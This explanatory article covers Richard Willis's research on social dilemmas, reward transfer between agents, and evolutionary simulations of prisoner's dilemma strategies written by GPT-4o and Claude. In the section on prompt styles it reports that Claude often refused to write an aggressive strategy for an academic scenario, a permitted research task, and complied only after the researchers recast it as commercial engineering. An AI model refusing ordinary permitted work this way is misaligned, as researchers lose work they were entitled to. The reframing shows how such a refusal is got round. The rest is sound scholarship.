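# Richard Willis: research on social dilemmas and cooperation between AI agents

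## Who is Richard Willis, and what has he published?

Richard Willis is a postdoctoral researcher at King's College London. He works on multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that deals with several autonomous programs acting in the same environment. He studies cooperation, asking when a group does well as a whole if each agent pursues its own reward. His doctoral work mostly concerned how to change the incentives so that selfish agents would benefit from cooperating. Since 2025 he has also been testing strategies that large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) write for such situations, without changing the incentives.

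### Social dilemmas

Nearly all of his papers concern social dilemmas, in which each agent can gain by acting selfishly, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none does. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) give the example of villagers who log a shared forest. Each villager profits by taking extra trees, but if they all do, the forest degrades and there is less timber for everyone. Their other examples include farmers who routinely give their animals antibiotics, which helps the farm but breeds resistant bacteria, and users of file-sharing networks who download but never upload.

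The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Willis and colleagues build its payoffs from two rules: a player who defects collects 1, and a player who cooperates gives the other player 3. This gives the following rewards, with the row player's first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
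| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting gives a player exactly 1 more than cooperating (4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). Game theorists call such a choice dominant. But each defection also lowers the other player's payoff by 3, so the total falls from 6 to 4 with the first defection and to 2 with the second. If both players reason correctly, they get 1 each when they could have had 3. Many studies give 5 instead of 4 for exploiting a cooperator, as the political scientist Robert Axelrod did in his computer tournaments around 1980, and keep the other numbers the same. This increases the temptation to defect without changing the structure of the game.

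Willis and colleagues extend the pattern to any number of players with three conditions. An agent that cooperates must always raise social welfare, which they define as the unweighted sum of all agents' rewards. Each agent must always earn more by defecting. Every agent must also prefer universal cooperation to universal defection. A game that meets all three conditions is a strict social dilemma. Its only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which no player would gain by switching alone, is universal defection, which also gives the lowest social welfare.

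A dilemma is partial if a player does better by defecting only against some of the others' choices. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other, a driver does better by holding course only if the other swerves. In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, a hunter has reason to go off alone only if the partner does, and does best by joining the common hunt if the partner joins too.

Using the plain sum of rewards affects which games count as social dilemmas. If a group were instead judged by its worst-off member, following the philosopher John Rawls, the prisoner's dilemma would not count, because cooperating with a defector reduces the lowest reward from 1 to 0. The definition is also narrower than some in the literature, which admit games where the group does best if a few of its members defect. Willis has not always kept to this narrower definition. *Evaluating Collective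 Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a game that breaks the first condition, because the total reward is highest when exactly half the players contribute and any further contribution is wasted.

### Education and doctorate

Willis took a degree in physics at Oxford and a master's in applied mathematics at Imperial College London, and then worked as a research scientist in machine translation. He left to join the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI (STAI CDT), a doctoral programme supported by the British government's research funder. In STAI CDT's *Richard Willis*, on the centre's website, he says he wanted to "be involved with AI in a more fundamental way". He also saw "a good chance that AI will transform society" within a few decades, and hoped to spend his career reducing the risks and increasing the benefits. He does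 not say which risks. His research plan is to understand how different incentives produce different behaviour in a system of agents, and then to design mechanisms that favour social behaviour, with tools from game theory, economics, evolutionary computing and reinforcement learning.

He was in the centre's 2020 intake. Besides the centre's own grant, he had a studentship from the telecommunications company BT and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder. According to King's College London's *Richard Willis*, his principal supervisor was Michael Luck, who had moved to the University of Sussex by the time their joint article appeared, and his second supervisor was Maria Polukarov.

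Willis also regularly publishes with Yali Du, who leads the Cooperative AI Lab at King's, and Joel Leibo, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a visiting professor in Du's lab. King's does not list either of them as a supervisor of his doctorate. Willis is the first author of every paper below except a review and a software suite, and in 2025 he said of his doctoral years that "my work to date has been individual". This suggests that he did most of the work in the doctoral papers himself, with senior colleagues advising.

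It is unclear whether Willis has formally received his doctorate. His King's College London profile still describes him as a PhD student, but that is almost certainly out of date, since the university's *Team Members* page listed him among the lab's postdoctoral researchers in June 2026. However, researchers often start such posts between submitting a thesis and receiving the degree, and no thesis or notice of an award seems to be public.

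### The postdoctoral project

STAI CDT announced Willis's new post on 24 April 2025 in *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral role*. He was to start in June on a project under Du, "Evaluating the Cooperative Behaviour of Systems of Generative Agents". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, funds the project. According to *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, the institute chose 20 of over 300 applications in this round for grants worth up to £200,000 each, and expected results over the following 12 months.

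Willis illustrates the project with an AI assistant asked to book a doctor's appointment. The assistant could take the earliest slot or leave it for a patient who may be more seriously ill. One such booking hardly matters, but a great many assistants will face the same choice, and Willis worries that competition will push developers to sell assistants that put their own user first, however much that harms everyone else. The main deliverable he promised was an evaluation suite, a set of tests developers could use to check how their models handle social dilemmas.

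Du describes the aims with a different emphasis in King's College London's *King's scientists receive government funding to enable smooth transition to an AI-powered future* (2025). Her example is two driverless cars turning into the same road from opposite sides. If both are too selfish, they crash, and if both are too obliging, they wait for each other and block the traffic. The problem is as much about coordination as selfishness, since the best outcome requires one car to yield and the other to go. She wanted data on how likely each outcome is when common commercial models interact, to serve as a safety benchmark, and hoped later to study how such agents work alongside human decision-makers.

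Willis said of the move that he had valued the freedom of the PhD, but that his research had leaned towards theory and "sometimes felt removed from practical applications". He wanted a clearer route to real-world impact and more collaboration than he had as a student.

### Publications

His first paper in the field, written with Luck, was *Resolving Social Dilemmas Through Reward Transfer Commitment*. It proposes that agents commit, before play begins, to give one another fixed shares of their future rewards, so that each has a stake in how the others fare. Willis and Luck presented it in London in 2023 at the Adaptive and Learning Agents Workshop, a satellite of the field's main conference, the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS). The centre reported the paper's acceptance in *Matthew MacDermott, Alexander Goodall and Richard Willis have papers accepted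 to AAMAS* (2023).

This work grew into *Resolving Social Dilemmas with Minimal Reward Transfer*, with Du and Leibo as additional authors. It appeared as a preprint in October 2023 and in the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* in 2024. The paper gives a full mathematical treatment of the self-interest level, the central concept of his doctoral work, which measures how much of its own reward each agent can keep while it still has an incentive to cooperate.

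*A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023), a preprint from December 2023, surveys research in which several agents learn in a shared environment. Willis is the fourth of its five authors. The review draws on game theory, economics, the social sciences and evolutionary biology. It covers problems where the agents' goals are aligned and the difficulty is coordinating, and problems where the agents could gain by working together but their interests partly conflict. All of Willis's own research is on the second kind. The 2026 paper cites the review, still as a preprint, for what researchers know about getting reinforcement-learning agents to cooperate.

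Willis was working on both incentives and language models by January 2025, when a preprint on each appeared, five months before the new post began. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), with Du, Leibo and Luck, extends the measure from simple payoff tables to games that unfold over many steps, where it cannot be calculated directly. Willis and the co-authors instead train agents by trial and error, raising the share of reward the agents exchange until they cooperate. This method replaces a rougher, qualitative approach from the 2023 workshop paper. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), with Du and Leibo, examines whether strategies that language models write for a repeated prisoner's dilemma lead to cooperation.

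Willis and colleagues published the reinforcement-learning study in the main track of the 2025 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the large general conferences. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) published the language-model study at AAMAS 2025 as an extended abstract, a summary of a few pages. A second extended abstract at the same conference, by Willis and colleagues, condensed the 2024 journal article for a track that lets authors present work from the journal. The theory of incentives has therefore appeared in a journal article and a main-track paper, while the language-model experiments have so far appeared only in shorter or less selective formats. This difference gives some indication of how much review each has had, but little indication of which is right.

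In another publication, *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) use Willis's method and build a set of nine simulated environments in which reinforcement-learning agents face social dilemmas. In one of them, apples grow only if some agent stops picking them and cleans a polluted river instead. Zihao Guo and Shuqing Shi, both doctoral students in Du's lab, are joint first authors, and Willis is third of six authors. Training runs at least 50 times faster than in Melting Pot, the established suite from which most of the environments derive, because the simulation runs on graphics processors.

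Guo and colleagues check that each environment is a dilemma by plotting how the average rewards for cooperating and for defecting change with the number of other agents who cooperate. They use an older and looser definition than the one in Willis's article. Universal cooperation must earn more than both universal defection and being exploited, and defecting must earn more than cooperating either when few others cooperate ("fear") or when many do ("greed"). The training methods they supply include Willis's reward exchange, in which every agent gives away the same share of its reward. They use it as a middle option between agents that each keep their whole reward and agents that all receive one common reward. Guo and colleagues published the work in 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference.

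The latest paper, on hundreds of LLM agents, moves from two-player games to games for large groups. Willis wrote it with Du, Leibo and Jianing Zhao, a doctoral student in the lab, and they first posted it on 18 February 2026. It appears in the proceedings of a workshop on language models and game theory at AAMAS 2026 in Paphos, Cyprus, on 25 May. With the paper, they released open-source software for running the same tests on other models and games, which closely matches the evaluation suite Willis had promised a year earlier.

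They thank the EPSRC for funding and give the grant number UKRI849. This may well be the AI Security Institute's funding for Du's project, because the EPSRC helped run the institute's selection, Du is a co-author, and the subject is the same. But neither the institute nor King's gave a grant number when they announced the project, so the connection is only a reasonable guess.

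## How much reward must agents share before cooperation pays?

Suppose the villagers who log the shared forest sign a contract under which each gives a fixed fraction of their wood to the others. A villager then gains less from overlogging, because they keep only part of the extra wood, and more from restraint, because they receive a share of the extra wood their neighbours get from a healthier forest. If the fraction is large enough, even a villager who cares only about personal profit will stop overlogging.

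Willis calls this reward transfer. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) contrast it with other remedies for social dilemmas. Punishment can sustain cooperation if players meet repeatedly, but cheating can be hard to detect, and selfish agents may punish cooperators too. Designers of learning agents often add an internal bonus for helping others, but a self-interested agent has no reason to adopt one. Contracts about actions must specify what each agent will do in every situation. Reward transfer needs only one agreement before play, and it works even if the agents meet only once. An agent gives away part of its reward so that others have a reason to help it get more, and it can end up with more than if it had shared nothing.

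### Equal shares

In the simplest version, reward exchange, each of n agents keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the other n − 1. Its new reward is:

new reward = s × (own reward) + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' rewards)

At s = 1, agents keep all of their own rewards. At s = 1/n, every agent receives the average of all the rewards, so an agent can only increase its own reward by raising the total. Cooperation always raises the total in a social dilemma as Willis defines it, so s = 1/n is always low enough to make cooperation the better choice. The self-interest level, s\*, is the largest share that agents can keep while cooperation remains the better choice for each of them, whatever the others do. The lower s\* is, the more of their reward agents must give away.

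Take the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, where exploiting a cooperator earns 5. After the exchange, a player's own reward is as follows.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 5 − 5s |
| **Defect** | 5s | 1 |

Two cooperators earn 3 each and swap equal amounts, so they still have 3. A defector who exploits a cooperator earns 5 but keeps only 5s, and the cooperator receives the remaining 5 − 5s. Against a cooperator, cooperating is better when 3 is more than 5s, so s must be below 3/5. Against a defector, it is better when 5 − 5s is more than the 1 from mutual defection, so s must be below 4/5. Both conditions hold only below 3/5, so s\* is 3/5. At exactly 3/5, a player facing a cooperator is indifferent. In Willis's version, where exploitation earns 4, both conditions give 3/4.

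If both players cooperate, the transfers under the contract cancel out. With s just under 3/5, each player hands over about 1.2 and gets about 1.2 back, so both end with 3 instead of the 1 they would otherwise have had. Playing a known number of rounds does not change the threshold. In the last round, the players choose as they would in a single game because there are no later rounds to consider. Knowing this, they have no reason to choose differently in the round before, and so on back to the start.

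The threshold is just as simple in a linear public goods game. Each of n players has a dollar and decides how much to put into a common fund. The fund multiplies contributions by k, a number between 1 and n, and pays out the result equally to everyone, including those who gave nothing. A player who contributes a dollar gets back only k/n, a net change of k/n − 1, while each of the other players gains k/n. With reward exchange, the contributor's total change is:

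s × (k/n − 1) + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (n − 1) × k/n = k/n − s

A player therefore gains by contributing whenever s is below k/n, so s\* = k/n. If k is 2, each player can keep half of their reward in a group of four, but only a tenth in a group of 20. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* includes a variant in which the first part of each contribution is multiplied by more than the rest. When s is between the two thresholds, players contribute the first part and keep the rest, so cooperation can increase in stages as players share more.

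### Different shares for different agents

Equal exchange is wasteful if some agents have little effect on each other. Willis and colleagues therefore let each agent set a separate share for every other agent. The shares form a matrix with one row per giver, and each row adds up to 1 so that no reward is lost. They then look for the matrix that makes cooperation the better choice for every agent while maximizing the smallest share any agent keeps of its own reward. That smallest share is the general self-interest level, g\*. It can never be lower than s\*, because equal exchange is one of the options.

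Two three-player versions of the prisoner's dilemma show the difference. In both, a defector collects 1 and a cooperator provides 3 to others. The Symmetrical version splits the 3 between both other players, while the Cyclical version arranges the players in a ring and gives the whole 3 to one neighbour. With equal exchange, s\* is 3/5 in both. But in the Cyclical version, each player needs to share its reward only with the neighbour whose choice affects it, and a quarter is enough. That neighbour then gets back 0.75 of the 3 it provides by cooperating, which equals the 0.75 it would keep of the 1 it could earn by defecting. So g\* is 3/4 in the Cyclical version and 3/5 in the Symmetrical version.

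The gap widens as players join. In the Symmetrical game g\* is 3/(n + 2), while in the ring it does not change.

| Players | g\* if everyone affects everyone | g\* in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.75 |

In the Symmetrical game, a cooperator still gives up 1, but the benefit is spread over so many others that each has little reason to reward the cooperator for it. With 100 players, everyone would have to give away 97% of their reward. In an intermediate game, everyone affects everyone, but the effect halves with each step around a circle. In this game, g\* falls only to 3/7, about 0.43, however many players join, and each player needs to share reward with only its two nearest neighbours. The difficulty of reaching cooperation therefore depends more on how many others each agent's choice significantly affects than on the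 size of the group. Even one agent who affects many others can make cooperation harder to reach. If one "tycoon" plays with everyone else, and the others play only with the tycoon, g\* is again 3/(n + 2), because the tycoon has to reward every other player.

For games without such a regular pattern, Willis and colleagues find the best matrix with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity within linear limits. In a three-player game with arbitrary payoffs, this matrix raised the share that agents could keep from 0.364 under equal exchange to 0.487. The program has to check that no player would gain by defecting, for every combination of the other players' choices. This requires n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ checks for n players, which is 12 for three players, 5,120 for ten and over a million for 17. On a laptop, the calculation took a tenth of a second for ten players and 86 seconds for 17,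 and Willis and colleagues estimate that each further player roughly triples the time. They note that writing down the payoffs also becomes impractical, since a table for 30 players has about 30 billion entries. The method is therefore useful for small groups, or for large ones with enough symmetry to solve by hand.

Separate shares can also work in some games outside Willis's definition of a social dilemma. In one three-player example, the group does best if exactly two players cooperate. Equal exchange treats all three alike, so it cannot determine which one should defect. A tailored matrix can, if the players agree on their roles beforehand, but each player then keeps only 3/11 of its reward.

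### Signing and enforcing the contract

Reward transfer only works if agents cannot back out after the others have cooperated. Willis and colleagues leave the means of enforcement open and list several: reputation, courts, smart contracts (code that makes payments automatically under set conditions) and programs that inspect each other's code before they play. These methods are plausible for some settings, but the scheme also needs a reward that agents can hand over and that all of them value equally. Money suits this well, and the 2025 paper suggests that fishing nations could exchange shares of their fishing profits to reduce each nation's incentive to overfish, though a nation would have a reason to under-report its profits. The doctor's appointment in Willis's later project is a poor fit because a patient cannot give others 30% of an early slot. Enforcement and transfer are not problems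 in simulations, because the software moves the rewards.

Agents can also learn to work out their own commitments. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, agents that did so cooperated more successfully than agents trained with contract-based payments. But those payments differed from Willis's fixed shares of reward, so we cannot tell from this result whether commitments work better than fixed shares.

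Agents may also refuse to sign the contract, as Willis and colleagues concede for partial dilemmas such as Chicken. A driver who is confident that the other will swerve expects 4 from holding course, but only 3 if both sign and swerve. The same temptation can arise in a strict dilemma with more than two players. Suppose four people play the public goods game with k = 2. If all sign and contribute, each ends with $2. If only three do, they each get $1.50, still more than the $1 they would have without a contract, but the fourth gets $2.50. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs would remove this temptation, provided that the other three would not go on to make a contract without the fourth.

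Even if everyone signs, the result may seem unfair. Willis and colleagues consider a prisoner's dilemma in which one player's rewards are three times the other's, so that mutual cooperation earns them 9 and 3. The smallest transfers sufficient for cooperation leave them with 6 and 2, plus a surplus of 4. The richer player cannot keep the surplus without being tempted to defect again. If the poorer player takes it all, both end with 6, which is better than the 3 and 1 they would get from mutual defection, but the richer player might reasonably object. Willis and colleagues suggest a neutral "lawyer" who collects the surplus and distributes it among those who cooperated, by a rule agreed in advance. The players could then end with 8 and 4, for instance. Willis and colleagues leave open which rule is fair.

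### Estimating the level by training agents

An agent in a payoff table cooperates by choosing a single action, but *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) points out that in real life both cooperating and defecting can take a long series of actions that agents first have to learn. Researchers model such situations as Markov games, in which the agents' actions change the state of a shared world from one step to the next. These games have far too many possible strategies to list, so nobody can calculate s\* directly.

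*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* estimates this level by experiment instead. The new method replaces the workshop paper's qualitative judgement with a statistical test, and the team tried it on larger groups in three Melting Pot environments. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples. The more apples remain in a patch, the faster they grow back, and if an agent takes the last one, none grow there again. Clean Up, the game with the polluted river, also has seven agents, and no apples grow once pollution reaches 40%. Externality Mushrooms has five agents.

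Each agent has its own neural network and learns by Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Training starts with one agent and adds the others one at a time, without reward sharing, so that agents learn how the environment works before they have to interact with many others. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four managed the apples well, but groups of five or more stripped the patches, which left everyone worse off. The researchers then introduced reward exchange and lowered s to 1/n in nine steps, with 9,000 episodes of training at each step. They deliberately started from selfish groups because if even these come to cooperate at some value of s, selfishness is probably no longer stable there.

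They ran the whole procedure five times with different random seeds. Cooperation in these games comes in degrees, so they measured it by total reward. They used Dunnett's test, which compares several groups with one reference group, to find which values of s did significantly worse than the one with the highest average total. The estimate of s\* is the largest s that did not do significantly worse. These are the results near the threshold.

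| Share kept (s) | Commons Harvest: total reward | Clean Up: total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 (p = 0.01) | 3,646 (p < 0.01) |
| 0.29 | 540 (best) | 4,173 (p = 0.06) |
| 0.25 | 510 (p = 0.17) | 4,613 (best) |
| 0.22 | 524 (p = 0.27) | 4,289 (p = 0.20) |

The researchers counted a value as worse if p was below 0.1. This puts s\* between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. At 0.29, an agent gives away 71% of its reward, and an apple it picks is worth two and a half times as much to it as an apple picked by any other agent. In recordings of Clean Up from before agents exchanged rewards, three agents cleaned the river at the start and left as soon as apples appeared. After the exchange, one of them cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so its only reward was its share of what the others picked.

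The result for Commons Harvest is fairly convincing, since the total nearly doubles between 0.33 and 0.29. The result for Clean Up is less convincing, because the more common cut-off of 0.05 would have raised its estimate to the same range as that of Commons Harvest. There is therefore little evidence that one game is harder than the other.

Externality Mushrooms turned out not to be a social dilemma. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2, split among all five agents. Blue mushrooms give 3, split among everyone except the eater, and orange ones destroy red ones. Eating red gives an agent more at first, since its share of a green one is only 0.4. Reward exchange slightly lowered the total reward. To find out why, the researchers mixed agents trained in different ways and recorded the rewards of each mix over 225 episodes. The total was highest when one agent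 defected, which breaks the first condition of the definition of a social dilemma, and agents generally did better for themselves by cooperating. Cooperation benefits an agent because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats green ones gains later, when the others eat the new ones and it gets its share. The same check confirmed that Commons Harvest and Clean Up are social dilemmas.

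### How much depends on the learning algorithm?

Agents trained in a full group from the start ate almost only red mushrooms, against their own interest, because the benefit of green ones came too late for PPO to connect it with the choice. Agents trained in gradually growing groups learned to eat green ones. Poor learning, rather than a conflict of interest, may therefore explain why a group does badly, which makes s\* hard to interpret. The researchers added agents gradually partly to reduce such effects, but they cannot rule them out. Seven cooperating agents in Commons Harvest still collected less than one agent alone, so "full cooperation" here means only the best result these agents achieved, which was below the best possible.

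Sharing also affects learning directly, so sharing more than necessary can do harm. When the researchers trained fresh groups to check their estimates, those at s\* did better than those that shared everything equally. They suggest that an agent learns more easily which of its actions were useful when its own reward depends more on those actions. Tilbury and Radke, in *Dynamic Reward Sharing to Enhance Learning in the Context of Multiagent Teams*, likewise say that the sharing levels that best support learning depend on the domain, and they have their agents learn the levels themselves.

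The kind of network may also matter. Leibo and colleagues found that agents with larger networks attacked each other more often in an apple-gathering game but cooperated more in a hunting game. Willis's agents all had the same small type of network, so a different one might well give a different s\*. Willis and colleagues say that longer training or more seeds could shift the estimates, and that they lacked the computing power to check. With only five runs, the method also tends to give high estimates, because it accepts any s that the data cannot show to be worse.

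The fresh groups, whose members had trained only alone and had not yet learned to be selfish with others, even learned to cooperate slightly above the estimated s\*, though more slowly. The researchers explain that s\* is meant to get agents out of selfish behaviour, and that above it a group might still get stuck there. This is consistent with the definition. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters who trust each other will cooperate without sharing anything, yet s\* is 2/3, because cooperating is also the better choice against a partner who goes off alone only below that value. Cooperation can therefore arise with less sharing than s\* implies. Designers who control how their agents start out may need less sharing, but they risk having a group that turns selfish and stays that way.

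## Do strategies written by language models cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma?

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis and three co-authors study whether language models write strategies for the prisoner's dilemma that answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. They also study which kind of strategy would spread if users copied whatever earned the most. They keep Axelrod's payoffs, unlike reward transfer, which changes the payoffs until selfish agents have a reason to cooperate. The same two players meet for 1,000 rounds. Players who know which round is the last should in theory still defect throughout, but strategies that reciprocate tend to do well in practice.

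### Why write the strategy in advance?

In most earlier experiments, a model chose one move at a time. Here the model describes a complete strategy in words, and a second step turns the description into a Python function that takes the history of the match and returns "cooperate" or "defect".

Part of the reason was that models seemed to play badly when they chose one move at a time. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors against opponents that followed simple patterns. GPT-4 needed about three rounds to start beating an opponent that never changed its move, and it improved against one that cycled through the moves. But even GPT-4 did poorly against an opponent that copied GPT-4's previous move, which most people would find easy to exploit. When models wrote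 whole strategies instead, many of those strategies included working code to detect such patterns.

This reason is now much weaker. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) tested language models against 240 classical strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models did about as well as the best of these strategies, sometimes better, and reacted within a few rounds when an opponent changed its strategy.

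A user or developer can still read fixed code, test it and reject it before it runs, which is the other reason for using it. This is impossible if the model decides each move as it plays. Code also takes far less computation to run. One set of tournaments in the study involves about 111 million moves, and each would otherwise need its own call to a model. The drawback is that a fixed strategy can react to an opponent only in ways its author foresaw. The results therefore describe the strategies that models write, which may differ from how the same models would play if they chose each move during the game.

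### The strategies

Willis and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and asked each for strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. They also varied the style of the prompt:

- **Default:** the prompt explains the game and asks for a strategy.
- **Refine:** the model then lists criticisms of its strategy and rewrites it.
- **Prose:** the prompt describes a real-world situation with the same structure, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, without the language of game theory. The model writes a strategy for that situation and then adapts it to the game.

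Each combination has 25 strategies, for a total of 450. GPT-4o wrote the code for all of them, including Claude's, because the researchers did not want to measure differences in coding ability.

The Prose prompts did not hide the game very well, since both models still produced recognisably game-theoretic strategies. In one original scenario, academics had to decide whether to share their findings, and Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it. Claude stopped refusing when the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

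With the default prompt, cooperative and neutral strategies mostly began by cooperating and then followed something close to Tit-for-Tat, which repeats the opponent's last move. They cooperated with each other in at least 98% of rounds. Aggressive strategies usually opened with a defection. Those written by GPT-4o cooperated in 26–30% of rounds, depending on the opponent, and those written by Claude in 15–21%. In tournaments against 11 standard algorithms written by people, the aggressive strategies from both models scored poorly, while the cooperative and neutral ones scored well.

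These are the average points per round that GPT-4o's strategies earned against each other with the default prompt. Each column shows the earnings of one attitude.

| Opponent | Aggressive player earns | Cooperative player earns | Neutral player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive** | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| **Cooperative** | 2.09 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| **Neutral** | 2.26 | 2.99 | 2.99 |

An aggressive player scores 2.09 against a cooperative opponent's 1.55, but would have scored 3.00 by cooperating. Against an aggressive opponent, an aggressive player scores 1.81 and a cooperative one 1.55, so aggression can sustain itself once it is common. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation* (Willis, Du and Leibo, 2025), the short conference version, singles out this danger, but it covers only GPT-4o and omits the full paper's simulations, which show how often aggression takes over.

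### Which attitude takes over?

The simulations use a Moran process, a standard model of evolution in a small population. It starts with 12 players, each with one of the three attitudes, and repeats the following steps.

1. Every player plays a match against each of the other 11. For each match, it draws a strategy at random from the 25 for its attitude.
2. The process picks one player to copy. A player's chance of being picked is proportional to its total payoff.
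3. The copy replaces a player picked at random, whatever that player earned.
4. The process stops when all 12 players have the same attitude.

An attitude that dies out cannot return, so every run ends with a single winner. Luck matters a great deal, because a player who earns 20% more is only 20% more likely to be copied. If all attitudes earned the same, each of the 12 original players would have an equal chance of passing its attitude to the whole population, so an attitude's chance of winning would equal its starting share. Only a win rate above or below that share indicates an advantage or disadvantage.

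Willis and colleagues ran the process 100 times for each condition, starting with either four players of each attitude or eight aggressive players and two of each of the other attitudes. They also ran a noisy version, in which each move had a 10% chance of being flipped. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive players.

| | Equal start | Equal start, noise | Two-thirds aggressive | Two-thirds aggressive, noise |
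|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected by chance** | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| GPT-4o, Default | 14 | 16 | 66 | 59 |
| GPT-4o, Refine | 19 | 28 | 49 | 63 |
| GPT-4o, Prose | 13 | 23 | 35 | 60 |
| Claude, Default | 4 | 15 | 36 | 41 |
| Claude, Refine | 16 | 37 | 50 | 60 |
| Claude, Prose | 14 | 17 | 41 | 61 |

Aggression did better than chance in only one of the 24 conditions, with 37% compared to 33%. With 100 runs, the standard error is about 5 points, so that result could easily be luck. In most of the other conditions, aggression was at a clear disadvantage.

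The 66% for GPT-4o's default prompt is almost exactly the aggressive players' starting share. With eight aggressive players out of 12, all three attitudes earn about 1.94 points per round, so none has an advantage. Aggressive players would pull ahead if there were nine of them and fall behind if there were seven, so the researchers happened to start the population at its tipping point. Claude's aggressive strategies also do slightly better against each other than cooperative ones do against them, by 1.56 to 1.41. But on Claude's payoffs, aggressive players earn the most only when there are 11 of them, which is why they won just 36% of the runs that they began with a two-thirds majority.

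Willis and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o with self-critique showed "a significant risk" of ending up aggressive, particularly from an aggressive majority. From that start, it did so in 49% of noiseless runs. This is a high rate for a mostly aggressive population to stay that way, but it is 18 points below chance, so the strategies themselves pushed the population away from aggression.

### Noise and self-critique

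Noise increased the share of aggressive outcomes in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise hides aggression. Without noise, a player who breaks a run of mutual cooperation must be trying to exploit the other, but with noise it may be an accident, so there is less reason to retaliate.

The payoffs suggest that too much retaliation also played a part. With this much noise, two players who always tried to cooperate would average 2.89 points per round, but two strict Tit-for-Tat players would average only 2.25, because each accident sets off a series of reprisals. With the default prompt, Claude's cooperative strategies averaged just 2.07 against each other, while GPT-4o's averaged 2.62. Claude's rose to 2.51 with the Prose prompt, perhaps because a realistic scenario makes it more natural to allow for mistakes. When cooperators lose much of what they gain from each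 other, they also lose much of their advantage over aggressive players. Noise mostly weakened this advantage without giving aggressive players one, which fits the last column of the table, where five of the six results are between 59% and 63%, not far below chance.

The exception is GPT-4o's default prompt from an aggressive majority, where noise reduced aggressive outcomes from 66% to 59%. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but noise plausibly caused it by stopping aggression from sustaining itself. With noise, cooperative players earned 1.69 against aggressive ones, more than the 1.52 that aggressive players earned against each other.

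Self-critique improved the aggressive strategies of both models. Willis and colleagues call this potentially dangerous because it narrows the gap between aggressive and cooperative strategies, making aggression more viable. The simulations support this concern for Claude, where self-critique raised aggressive outcomes from 4% to 16% when strategies started in equal proportions, and from 36% to 50% when aggressive strategies started in the majority.

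GPT-4o's refined aggressive strategies, by contrast, earned more largely because they cooperated more, which helped their opponents even more than it helped them. A cooperative player's earnings against an aggressive one rose from 1.55 to 2.53, more than the 2.20 an aggressive player now earned against another. This made cooperation the better reply to aggression, and aggressive outcomes from an aggressive majority fell from 66% to 49%. Those outcomes were also less harmful, because a population of refined aggressive players averaged 2.20 instead of 1.81.

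### How far do the results generalise?

Willis and colleagues suggest that the models have a cooperative bias, possibly from training that aligns them with human values. Their main evidence is that neutral strategies behave almost exactly like cooperative ones, though they acknowledge that the models may simply have trouble telling the two attitudes apart in this game. Another possible explanation is that the models write strategies like Tit-for-Tat because it is famous and effective in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, not because they are inclined to cooperate. Since neutral and cooperative strategies behave so similarly, it matters little which of the two a run ends with, and the share of aggressive outcomes is more informative.

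The way the researchers prepared the strategies adds some uncertainty. They fixed bugs by hand when the intention was clear and replaced the strategy when it was not, so the code was probably better than what users would have got. If GPT-4o misread some of Claude's descriptions when coding them, those errors would count as Claude's. In their 2026 paper, Willis and colleagues instead had each model code its own strategies, and kept faulty logic as long as the program ran. All 100 runs of a condition draw on the same 75 strategies, so more runs would give a more precise result for those strategies but would not show how different a fresh set might be.

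Both models date from 2024, and newer ones have long replaced them. Willis and colleagues released their code so that others could repeat the analysis. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) did so with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two from Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It used the same design, except that it ran each condition 500 times and each company's model coded its own strategies.

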